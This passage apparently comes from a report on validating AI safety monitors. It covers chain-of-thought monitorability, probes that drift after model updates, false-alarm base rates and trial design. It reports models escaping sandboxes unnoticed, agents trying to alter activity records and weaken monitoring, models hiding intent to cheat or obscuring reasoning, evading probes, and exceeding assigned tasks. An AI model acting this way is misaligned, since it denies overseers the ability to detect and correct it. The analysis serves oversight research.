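Monitors that read actions also became less effective against newer models. In another of the institute's experiments, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off.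 A newer model, identified only by a code name, succeeded in 32 percent of its attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated series of actions, which is consistent with the argument about long plans.

Models also often suspect that they are being tested. In one set of tests before release, Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 percent of its runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Such a suspicion makes a good result harder to extend to real use, where the model may not have the same suspicion. It doesn't prove, however, that the model changed its behavior.

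Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI has reported agents that tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents' reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had succeeded in tampering with it. Taylor and colleagues report that some properties they track are weakening faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

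### What is driving the decline

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for causes in how developers build and train models. It follows two indirect measures, controllability and the ability to reason without writing. One influence on the second is pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Researchers measure progress in this stage by perplexity. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

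perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Raising that probability to one half lowers its perplexity to 2. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing anything down. This is a problem for monitoring because developers want low perplexity from pretraining. Avoiding this side effect would mean accepting the monitorability tax.

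Some changes in architecture have the same effect. Unlike an ordinary transformer, a looped model sends its results through the same layers several times before it writes each token. Its effective depth is the number of layers multiplied by the number of passes, so a 48-layer model has a depth of 192 with four passes and 384 with eight, although the model is no larger. More of the reasoning can then happen between one token and the next.

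*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested how the number of passes a model makes through its layers affects monitorability, using two small models in which that number can be changed. The user suggested an answer, and a monitor had to judge from the model's reasoning whether the model had relied on the suggestion. When the smaller model was told to conceal this, going from four passes to eight lowered its monitorability from 77.9 to 41.8 percent on logic problems, from 40.8 to 23.6 percent in science and from 54.4 to 43.6 percent in engineering. Monitorability hardly changed on the other five tasks. Accuracy stayed about the same on most tasks, so a general decline in performance does not explain the drops.

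Wang and colleagues found that looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth, though this comparison is noisier because the models also differed in their training. Looping therefore seems to be a risk in some tasks but not enough on its own to make a model unreadable. OpenAI says Astra uses looping only slightly and attributes the model's lower monitorability mainly to its greater ability.

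Evidence conflicts on whether reinforcement learning makes a model's reasoning harder to control. In March, OpenAI found that controllability fell as one model received more reinforcement learning. By November, it had concluded that reinforcement learning can raise controllability, as can training on text written by other models. Both findings may be correct, since the March result came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, while the later study, according to the Russian business magazine Инк, covered OpenAI's own models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. But the March result no longer supports a general expectation that more training makes reasoning harder to control.

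Rewarding or penalizing a model's reasoning text is the most direct way to spoil it as a warning signal. In a 2025 OpenAI study, Baker and colleagues penalized a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. Under enough pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it. Similarly, a hospital that punished staff for every abnormal reading might get fewer abnormal readings without healthier patients. OpenAI says it doesn't apply such pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models, but that may not be enough. A 2025 study by Drori and colleagues found that rewarding only a model's outputs can also make its reasoning less informative.

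The clearest difference between a model and a patient's blood is that a model may learn about monitoring from the text it trains on. In a 2026 study by Haskins, Chughtai and Engels, training on documents about monitoring led models to obscure their reasoning. Reports about how companies monitor their models are public, and later models may train on them.

### Does more control mean less monitorability?

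People alarmed by Astra's 60.9 percent assume that a model with more control over its reasoning is harder to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) tested this assumption by comparing controllability with monitorability in 12 models. It separated instructions to leave something out of the reasoning from instructions to add something to it or change its style.

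On a set of physics problems, models that were better at adding text or changing its style tended to be easier to monitor (correlations of 0.29 to 0.74), while models that were better at leaving things out tended to be harder to monitor (−0.55 and −0.37). A correlation of 1 means that two rankings match perfectly, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. The pattern was weak or different on other tests. In one involving moral judgments, models that were better at any kind of control, including leaving things out, tended to be easier to monitor.

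Twelve models are too few for firm conclusions. Nearly all of them scored close to the maximum on the physics test and close to the minimum on the moral one, so small errors could have changed the rankings. Van Deventer and colleagues call the correlations descriptive and note that they did not test deliberate concealment. Still, a single score that combines writing in lowercase with leaving out words may hide the ability that matters, leaving things out, which they recommend reporting separately.

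The low scores from March were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. The researchers found that two of the open models they studied began their reasoning with the word "Okay" more than 99 percent of the time, so an instruction to write in capitals, for example, failed at the first word. When the researchers prevented the usual openings, average compliance rose from 8 to 25 percent in one model and from 3 to 23 percent in the other, and adding an example of what they wanted raised it further. Some of the low scores apparently reflected a habit in how the models began their reasoning, which would not stop a model from leaving something out later.

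Other evidence is mixed. In the study by Haskins and colleagues, some kinds of controllability, but not others, predicted how much models obscured their reasoning after reading about monitoring. According to Инк, OpenAI found that models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor in some tests. OpenAI calls both of its measures imperfect proxies, but thinks that together they show models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Controllability is best read as a warning to retest the monitor. It can't replace the monitorability score, which at least tests whether a monitor recognizes something in the text.

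### Training models to be easier to monitor

Some researchers think developers should train models to produce readable reasoning, instead of treating it as a lucky by-product to protect. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) compares the problem with transfer learning, in which people use what a network learned on one task for another. A model learns to reason because reasoning helps it produce answers that earn rewards. A monitor uses that reasoning to predict how the model will behave, but the training doesn't guarantee that it will be useful for this.

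The paper tests its method on models that training had made harder to monitor, whether by shortening their reasoning, by directly pressuring them to satisfy a monitor, or through side effects of other training material. The method restored much of the lost monitorability. In models without such losses, it improved the predictions of both reasoning monitors and activation probes on three benchmarks. The decline in monitorability is therefore not simply an inevitable result of greater ability, at least in the models tested.

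*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that a common form of reinforcement learning, in which a computer checks the model's answers to set the reward, can make reasoning easier to monitor as a side effect. Developers normally use this method after training a model on long examples of reasoning. The claim would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's findings if it applied to every model and task, but both can be true if the effect depends on the model and its training tasks.

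Developers who train a model to do well with a particular monitor can no longer treat that monitor's score as independent evidence, because a higher score could mean only that the model has learned what the monitor responds to. They would need a test that played no part in the training, ideally with a different monitor and a different kind of misbehavior. *Monitorability Is Trainable* says that training for monitorability should avoid giving a model more selective control over how readable its reasoning is.

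### A probe after a model update

OpenAI is exploring activation monitoring as a supplement to Astra's written reasoning, but an update can also change the activations that a probe reads. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) examines what happens when a developer updates a model but leaves the probe and its threshold unchanged.

Researchers trained linear probes to recognize harmful prompts and set each threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of harmless ones. They then ran the unchanged probes on updated versions of the same models. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent when a probe trained on the base version of Mistral-7B was run on the version tuned to follow instructions. The probe's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, fell by only 0.0058.

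A false-alarm rate can change this much without AUROC because the two measure different things. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the false-alarm rate at a threshold T depends on

z = (T − μ) ÷ σ

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent corresponds to a z of about 2.33. Suppose an update raises every score, harmful or harmless, by 1.3 standard deviations. Then z falls to 1.03, and about 15 percent of harmless prompts set off the alarm. AUROC doesn't change, because the prompts stay in the same order. The real updates also changed the spread of the scores. When Shire and Kim allowed for changes in both average and spread, they could account for the new false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90 percent of 63 cases.

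The table applies their averages for Mistral to 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful. That mix is invented.

| | Before update | After update, old threshold | After update, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts flagged | 40 | 79 | 35 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 100 | 1,497 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 28% | 5% | 26% |

The update nearly doubled the number of harmful prompts caught, but reviewers would have had to examine 15 times as many false alarms. A different update, from one tuned version of Mistral-7B to the next, was more dangerous because it cut the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught from 73.8 to 36.5 percent. The AUROC again barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973, and the people on duty might have welcomed the update because it also led to fewer false alarms.

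Some updates raised the false-alarm rate much more than others. In the first part of the study, where most updates turned a basic model into one that follows instructions, the rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests. In the second part, where most updates were to models that already followed instructions, it doubled in two of nine tests and fell by more than half in one. In four later steps of post-training, the rate stayed between 0.78 and 1.06 times its previous value. The two parts also used different data and presented prompts to the models differently, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

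Safety training raised the false-alarm rate more than general instruction training did. After 100 steps of training on safety preferences, the rate at the worst layer was 10 times its target, compared with 1.4 times after 100 steps of general instruction training. A developer who responds to an incident with more safety training may therefore also make the alarm less reliable.

### Resetting the threshold

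Developers can fix the false-alarm problem without new labels or any change to the probe. They run a saved collection of harmless prompts through the updated model and choose a new threshold that again flags 1 percent of them. In all nine tests in the first part of the study, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target.

This reset resembles zeroing a capnograph with gas that contains no carbon dioxide. Zeroing removes a false baseline but doesn't show that the device responds correctly when carbon dioxide is present. Checking that requires gas with a known concentration, just as checking a probe requires prompts already known to be harmful. After the reset, the nine probes caught between 35 and 72 percent of harmful prompts. Most caught about the same share as before or more, but in the Mistral example the share fell from 39.6 to 35.1 percent.

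A developer can also check whether a reset is needed by comparing the average and spread of the scores on harmless inputs before and after the update. Across many layers of the models, this check flagged 92 percent of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on a substantial drop in AUROC flagged only 2 percent. The check wrongly flagged about 10 percent of the other cases. A developer who publishes only a probe's AUROC after an update could therefore miss nearly all such changes in the false-alarm rate.

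The remedy depends on trustworthy stored prompts, because tampering with even a few of them could disable the alarm. An attacker who controls the update could also weaken detection of one type of harm without triggering either check. In the experiment, a test using labeled harmful prompts that the developer kept secret revealed this weakening, but the researchers added the test only after seeing the attack's results.

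The study covers small open models and doesn't show that any company leaves its probes unchanged when it updates a product. It also concerns harmful requests, which are much easier to label than lies. If an update made a deception probe miss more lies, developers might not have the reliable examples they would need to notice.

Models can also learn to evade probes. Shire and Kim cite experiments in which researchers trained models to change their activations so that a probe no longer detected its target. Some models also evaded monitors that were not used in their training. The researchers produced this effect deliberately, so their results don't show that ordinary training will. But a developer who uses a probe's score as a reward could encourage it by accident, just as with written reasoning.

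### Moving a probe to another model

Resetting a threshold works only if the probe's weights still fit the new model. An entirely different model may produce a longer or shorter list of activations, and the same position in the list may represent something else. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) avoids both problems by describing each new text by its similarity to several hundred reference texts that every model processes.

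If u contains a model's activations for the new text and v its activations for a reference text, their distance is the angle

θ = arccos(u · v ÷ (|u| × |v|))

Using 300 reference texts gives 300 angles, regardless of the model's size. A probe trained on one model's angles can then work on another model's angles without labeled examples from the new model. The method works to the extent that different models represent the same texts as similar.

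On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85 percent of the original probes' advantage over chance. At that rate, an AUROC of 0.95, which is 0.45 above chance, would fall to about 0.88. The loss varied widely between datasets. When the probes moved between models, AUROC fell only from 0.962 to 0.959 on one set of general-knowledge questions, but from 0.891 to 0.725 on questions designed to attract common false beliefs. For predicting unsafe replies, the researchers chose the source model that had transferred best to other models, and AUROC still fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on one dataset and from 0.875 to 0.836 on another.

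This weakens the objection that every new model needs a completely new probe. Bakker and Louizos also found that probes of this kind withstand updates better than standard ones. But the models were small, and the researchers did not test deception. Transfer sometimes failed even though a probe trained directly on the new model could detect the property well. A developer with no labeled examples from the new model could not be sure of recognizing such a failure.

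## What it would take to validate an AI warning signal

Resetting a probe's threshold after an update restores the false-alarm rate its developer chose, but that rate also has to be low enough for how rarely the danger occurs. Serious misbehavior by AI agents is probably very rare, so even a small false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than true ones.

### Ten harmful tasks in a million

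Suppose agents carry out a million tasks, 10 of which are harmful. A monitor with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent catches 9 of the 10, but it also flags about 10,000 harmless tasks, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is correct. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alarm, checking them all takes nearly 1,700 hours. With the same sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, the monitor raises only about 100 false alarms, and checking all the alarms takes about 18 hours.

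If π is the share of tasks that are harmful, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = πs ÷ (πs + (1 − π)f)

For half the alarms to be correct, f has to be about as small as πs, which in this example is 9 in a million.

Many tests of monitors contain far more failures than real use would, which makes the monitors' alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), agents failed in 144 of 165 runs, and 97 to 99 percent of the detector's alarms were correct. A detector that catches 70 percent of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, would do about as well on those runs. If only 1 percent of runs failed, fewer than 7 percent of its alarms would be correct. The paper acknowledges this and advises teams to set the threshold by the number of alarms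 they can handle. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives similar advice and cites an experiment in which reviewers could examine 2 percent of an agent's work, which would be 20,000 reviews for a million tasks.

Much lower alarm rates are possible. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor examined tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, fewer than one in 10,000, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. None set off the most serious alert. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but this is a weak test of sensitivity because employees can report only what they notice, and the monitor may still miss cases that are harder to spot.

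### False alarms add up over a task

A monitor that checks every step of a task has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each of n steps has a false-alarm rate of p and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a warning signal has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent in a 10-step task and 64 percent in a 20-step task. Keeping that chance to 5 percent in a 10-step task requires a rate of about 0.5 percent per step. Keeping it to 0.01 percent in a 100-step task requires a rate of about one false alarm per million steps.

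Real steps are not independent, so the false alarm rate per step, p, doesn't determine the rate per task. If the same tasks set off the alarm at every step, the rate per task is no higher than p. If no task has more than one false alarm, the rate can be as high as n × p, where n is the number of steps. Developers therefore have to measure the rate per task directly. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the risk as the chance that a safe sequence sets off the alarm at any point.

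Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested a probe that reads an agent's activations just before each output and predicts whether that output will reveal a secret. The agent held a secret, such as a password-like token, and a second agent asked for it over as many as 20 rounds. On Qwen3-32B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98. At a threshold meant to flag 5 percent of harmless outputs, it caught 31 of 38 leaks.

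But the conversations in which the agent never gave in typically contained 23 outputs that the probe scored, and 59 percent set off at least one alarm. If the alarms had been independent, the figure would have been about 69 percent. A developer who only sends each flagged output to a reviewer might accept this, but one who stops the agent at the first alarm would interrupt most harmless conversations. When Raghav raised the threshold until about one in twenty of these conversations set off an alarm, the probe caught 10 of the 38 leaks. Even that result is optimistic, because Raghav chose the threshold on the test conversations. A threshold chosen on the training conversations flagged 29 percent of the harmless test conversations.

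### Alarm overload in hospitals

Hospital staff have lived with too many alarms for decades. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Of these, 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Nurses with research training examined 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8 percent false. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous rhythm, 93 percent were for episodes too short to treat.

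Oximeters cause many false alarms. Pierson's *Pulse Oximeter Alarms* describes a study of a children's intensive care unit in Boston, where an observer counted about ten alarms an hour at each bed. The oximeter's saturation alarm accounted for 43 percent of them. Of these saturation alarms, 91 percent were false, 4 percent signaled a real but unimportant drop, and only 5 percent signaled a drop that mattered.

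Estimates of the share of clinical alarms that are false vary with the unit and the definition. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites shares of 86 to 99.5 percent, while *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research in which 15.3 percent of alarms were false and 70.8 percent were valid. A valid alarm may still require no action. Under the international standard for medical alarms, an alarm is actionable if staff are expected to intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a patient's decline. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, fewer than 23 percent of intensive care alarms meet this definition.

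Staff who hear hundreds of unimportant alarms may stop responding. Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose monitor repeatedly warned of a low heart rate before the heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the warnings, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites 566 alarm-related deaths reported by the FDA.

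The saturation alarm remains useful despite its false alarms partly because a nurse can often check an alarm by looking at the patient and the sensor. Checking is even easier in the operating room, where the anesthetist stays with one patient. AI oversight is more like intensive care, with a few reviewers responsible for many agents. A reviewer may have to reconstruct hours of an agent's work to judge a single alarm. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) expect the same bottleneck that computer security teams already face. Security analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71 percent of staff in security operations centers experience burnout.

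### Gao's audit of probes as alarms

A high AUROC does not show that a probe can keep false alarms within a set limit. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes in four settings. For each setting, Gao used separate harmless cases to set two thresholds. With 95 percent confidence, the first should flag no more than 5 percent of new harmless cases, and the second no more than 10 percent.

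| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught at the 5% limit | Caught at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request has high stakes (probe and text combined) | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| A model will refuse a request (probe and text combined) | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| An agent will obey a planted instruction (probe averaging over tokens) | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
| An agent will fail a task in customer-management software (probe) | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

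A planted instruction is text in a tool's output that tells the agent to do something its user never asked for. At the 5 percent limit, the averaging probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed a planted instruction at least once. Its AUROC of 0.922 is for single attempts, but the alarm applied to sets of up to ten attempts at the same task, as in a system that retries. One high-scoring harmless attempt was enough to cause a false alarm, so the threshold had to be above the scores of almost all harmless attempts in a set. With no detections in 38 cases, the probe's true sensitivity at that threshold is very likely below 8 percent.

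A different probe, which read only the last token, caught 20 of the 38 cases at the 10 percent limit on false alarms, but it also flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 19 percent. If the new cases resembled the ones used to set the threshold, a rate that high would occur by chance less than once in 500 tests. Since the model was the same, the most likely explanation is that the tasks had changed.

For the customer-management software, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting a threshold. That was too few for either limit, so the procedure set no threshold. The alarm could then never sound, and a careless analyst could have reported this as a false-alarm rate of zero.

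No setting met Gao's requirements for a valid alarm policy. One requirement, a judgment call, was to catch at least 80 percent of the dangerous cases at both limits. The test of planted instructions fell two cases short of its planned minimum of 40, and both tests on agents used a single model with 7 billion parameters. The audit therefore can't show that probes in general make bad alarms. On high-stakes requests, adding the probe to a text monitor raised the share caught at the 5 percent limit from 38 to 64 percent.

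The audit does show that AUROC is no substitute for testing the alarm. In one exploratory analysis, Gao trained a probe to do well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the share of cases it caught rose from 78 to 81 percent, with fewer false alarms.

Monitors that read an agent's actions can have the same problem. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), 25 of 48 monitors raised no alerts when false alarms were limited to 10 percent. These monitors sorted agents' work into a few risk levels, and so many successful tasks reached the highest level that raising alerts even there would have exceeded the limit.

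### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

The minimum number of harmless cases follows from a short argument. Suppose a developer scores m independent harmless tasks and sets the threshold at the highest score. The danger is that all m happened to score low, so that more than a share α of future harmless tasks will exceed the threshold. The chance of this is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep it at or below δ, the developer needs

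m ≥ log δ ÷ log(1 − α)

For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05. The table shows the minimum for several false-alarm rates. It also shows how many false alarms each rate would cause in the example, where 10 tasks in a million are harmful and the sensitivity is 90 percent.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless cases needed | False alarms per million tasks | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
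| 5% | 59 | 50,000 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 | 8% |

These numbers hold only if the harmless cases are independent and come from the same kind of work as the monitor's future tasks. Ten attempts at one task therefore count as one case. The numbers also don't measure the monitor's sensitivity, since a threshold set at the highest harmless score may be above the scores of most harmful tasks too. More cases let the developer choose a lower threshold with the same confidence. With 100 harmless cases, for example, Gao could use the second-highest score as the threshold for the 5 percent limit.

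Developers can collect this many cases fairly easily. If only 10 tasks in a million are harmful, a random sample of 2,995 ordinary tasks will almost certainly contain none. In a sample of 29,956, the chance of at least one is about 26 percent. A harmful task with the highest score would raise the threshold and cause the alarm to miss others like it, so someone should inspect the top-scoring tasks before setting the threshold.

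### How many harmful cases a miss rate needs

The same formula applies to missed dangers, but harmful tasks are much harder to find. If a monitor misses at least 1 percent of harmful tasks, the chance that it catches all of 299 independent ones is at most 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5 percent. A developer who wants 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 percent therefore needs 299 harmful tasks without a miss. With one miss, the number rises to 473. Showing that the miss rate is below 10 percent takes only 29 tasks without a miss, which may be a more realistic first goal.

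If 10 in every million tasks were harmful, agents would have to complete about 30 million tasks to produce 299 real harmful ones, and someone would have to find them without relying on the monitor. Many of these cases would not be independent. For instance, the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face influenced one another, so they can't count as hundreds of separate tests.

Random checks of unflagged work, such as the 5 percent that OpenAI's system sends on for review, can reveal a common failure but not a rare one. If reviewers examine 50,000 of the million tasks in the example and find nothing harmful, they can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 60 unflagged tasks per million are harmful. That limit is six times the total number of harmful tasks in the example, including those the monitor caught. If an AI model does the checking, it may also miss some of the same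 cases as the monitor.

### Where the known cases could come from

Researchers can stage as many harmful situations as they need and control what the agent is allowed to do. Financial Express reports that UK AISI used simulated cyberattacks to test whether models would go beyond their assigned task. GPT-6 Astra completed a full attack through another project's software in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did this much less often when the instructions stated that anything not listed was off limits. Researchers can use such tests to check whether a monitor detects a known violation and how a change in the rules affects the model, but not to estimate how often models break rules in ordinary work.

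Staging works better for actions than for lies, because Raghav could identify every leak by searching the agent's output for the secret, but no search can establish whether a model believes what it writes. Smith and colleagues give an example from MASK, a widely used honesty test, in which Google's Gemini almost always dropped its assigned persona when told that it could stop roleplaying. But when its instructions stated that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, Gemini was very hard to persuade otherwise. A false statement looks like acting in the first case and like a sincere mistake in the second. A deception detector should probably ignore both, but a careless test would label both as lies.

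Models trained to have a known flaw give researchers more control. For a good blind test, an outside team can give a model a secret goal and see whether the developer's monitors detect it. But as with the loan-summary model, the training may produce only a habit, not an intention to deceive. Researchers can also try to implant a belief by training a model on invented documents that treat it as true. Smith and colleagues point out that this sometimes fails, and that checking whether it worked raises the same difficulty as checking any other model's beliefs. Asking the model doesn't help if it has also learned to hide the belief.

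Real incidents are the only cases that certainly resemble the danger, but they are few, and we know only about those that somebody detected. AISI used examples that people had found by hand to estimate how many cases its cheating monitor missed. The best incidents for this purpose leave evidence outside the model. A configuration error had made one test impossible to solve, and a model taking it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off an ordinary security alert, so investigators could establish what happened without relying on the model's account.

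Some researchers use the chain of thought as ground truth, because a model that writes out a plan to deceive is easy to label. Smith and colleagues consider this reasonable for current models but warn that it labels every unstated deception as honest. A detector could then get a perfect score by recognizing only the deceptions stated in the chain of thought, which a monitor can already read.

Since each source fails in a different way, a developer needs all three. Staged cases can provide a large sample, trained models can test for hidden flaws, and real incidents can show whether the other two were realistic. If a monitor caught 95 percent of staged break-ins but only three of six real ones, the staged cases would be too easy.

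### Testing what the reading measures

To establish analytical validity, researchers need to test a signal on pairs of cases that differ only in the property it is named for. Raghav did this by replaying leaks under a rule that allowed the agent to share the secret. The probe's scores hardly changed, so it was mostly detecting upcoming disclosures, whether or not they broke a rule. Such a signal can still be useful if it is named accurately. A capnograph, for example, measures carbon dioxide, and the anesthetist infers from the reading whether the tube is in the wrong place.

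The study should also compare the warning signal with a simpler method. In Raghav's experiment, a classifier that counted words in the latest message had an AUROC of 0.96, almost as good as the probe's 0.98. An outsider without access to the model's activations could run it. The developer should write down the pass marks before the test, as Goldsack and colleagues recommend for medical devices, and use the test cases only once.

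### Running the alarm silently

The next study would test clinical validity by running the monitor on real work without showing anyone its alarms, much as Sun and colleagues recorded saturation on hospital wards. All existing safeguards would stay on. Investigators who could not see the monitor's scores would judge what each agent had done and what it had been permitted to do, using network logs and other records the agent could not alter. They would examine every flagged task and a sample of unflagged ones, with extra attention to tasks where an agent had enough access to do serious damage.

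Real incidents are too rare to measure a monitor's sensitivity, so the developer would mix staged ones into the same stream of work, ideally at least 299 for each type of danger. The developer should report how many the monitor caught at a threshold fixed in advance, how many harmless tasks (rather than steps) set off an alarm, and how much time passed between the alarm and the harm. The timing matters because an alarm that sounds after the agent has copied the passwords may be counted as correct even though it came too late to prevent anything.

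### Testing whether acting on alarms reduces harm

An accurate alarm can make matters worse if the response to it disrupts good work. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict when an agent would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the agent either received a warning or had to undo its last action and try again. On a set of questions that required combining several facts, these interventions cut one model's success rate from 64 percent to less than 39 percent. The same monitor hardly affected another model.

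Vasudev and colleagues explain the difference with a simple formula. If p is the share of tasks that fail without the alarm, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful tasks that it spoils, then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The intervention helps only if p, the agent's failure rate without it, is greater than d ÷ (r + d), where r is the share of would-be failures it rescues and d is the share of would-be successes it ruins. In a pilot of 50 simulated household tasks, r was about 12 percent and d about 56 percent, so the break-even failure rate was about 82 percent. The agent failed 89 percent of the time, which suggested that intervening would help. In the full test, warnings raised its success rate from 5.8 to 8.6 percent.

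That formula gives a rescued task and a spoiled one equal weight, but preventing a break-in may be worth spoiling many tasks. In the example with a million tasks, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent means about 1,100 false alarms for each true one. Even if stopping the agent always prevents the harm, it is worthwhile only if the average harm is more than 1,100 times as bad as a needless stop. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent, the ratio falls to about 11. A developer could therefore be justified in sending every alarm to a reviewer but not in stopping the agent each time.

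Only a prospective trial can show whether the whole arrangement reduces harm. Developers would randomly assign groups of agents to either the existing safeguards plus the new alarm or the existing safeguards alone. By the formula used earlier for oximetry, the trial would need about 1.1 million tasks in each arm if the alarm prevented nine out of ten harmful outcomes, and about 4.7 million if it prevented half. Anesthesiologists could never recruit that many patients, but OpenAI's monitor examined tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. A large developer could probably run a trial of this size, although it would need more tasks if agents in the same group influenced one another.

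The investigators would have to look equally hard for harm in both arms. Otherwise a new AI alarm could seem to increase the incidents it was meant to prevent, just as oximeters made low oxygen look more common in the Danish trial. The trial should begin with agents whose access is limited and whose mistakes people can undo. Staged emergencies would also test the human response and the automatic stop, which failed in OpenAI's September incident.

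### When to test again

A validation result applies only to the model, monitor and type of work studied. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that organizations record how many false alarms and misses they will tolerate, and recalibrate thresholds on a regular schedule and after major changes to the system. Probes should also be retested when the average or spread of their scores on harmless tasks shifts. A new tool, wider permissions or a new type of task should trigger a retest too, since the false-alarm rate in Gao's study nearly doubled without any change to the model.

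After every update, developers can automatically recheck the false-alarm rate on harmless tasks and the sensitivity on staged cases, without repeating the whole validation. They should keep some of the staged cases secret so that later models don't train on them. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor by simulating more than 54,000 internal tasks. A sample that size would be large enough to certify a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent if the tasks were independent. A new randomized trial would make sense when the response to alarms changes, or when retests suggest that the monitor no longer detects the same danger.

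### Who should see the data

If a developer reports only its own alarms, outsiders cannot count the misses. Independent evaluators also need the scores and records of unflagged tasks, and permission to insert test cases that the developer has not seen. They should also look for activity that never reaches the monitor, a gap that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI.

Some of this data is private, and in ordinary commercial use it may be split among companies. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that a bank's record of what its agents did can be scattered among several firms that don't share it. Evaluators could work inside each company and publish only the counts. At a minimum, a developer could preserve the scores and thresholds, as Gao did, so that others can recompute the results.

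### Is this more than medicine asked of oximetry?

It would be unreasonable to forbid developers to use an AI alarm until it had passed a trial that the oximeter never passed. The American Society of Anesthesiologists made oximetry compulsory without trial evidence that it saved lives. Even the saturation alarm's record in the Boston unit would look poor in an AI monitor, since only 5 percent of alarms pointed to a real and relevant problem. UK AISI says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood, but agents are already in use, and an imperfect alarm that sends cases to a reviewer is usually better than none.

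Anesthetists could do without such a trial because they had a ground truth, understood the injury and had a safe remedy. An AI alarm for internet contact from a sealed sandbox comes close to meeting these conditions, so developers could reasonably adopt it without a trial too. Later studies would have more to prove for a deception score, which is much further from meeting them. The disappointing blood pressure trials give another reason to test whether acting on such a score helps.

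The standard of proof should also depend on what people do when the alarm doesn't go off. A developer who adds a probe to existing safeguards mainly risks wasting reviewers' time. But a developer who gives agents wider access because the probe has found nothing is relying on its miss rate being low, and should have the 299 cases first.
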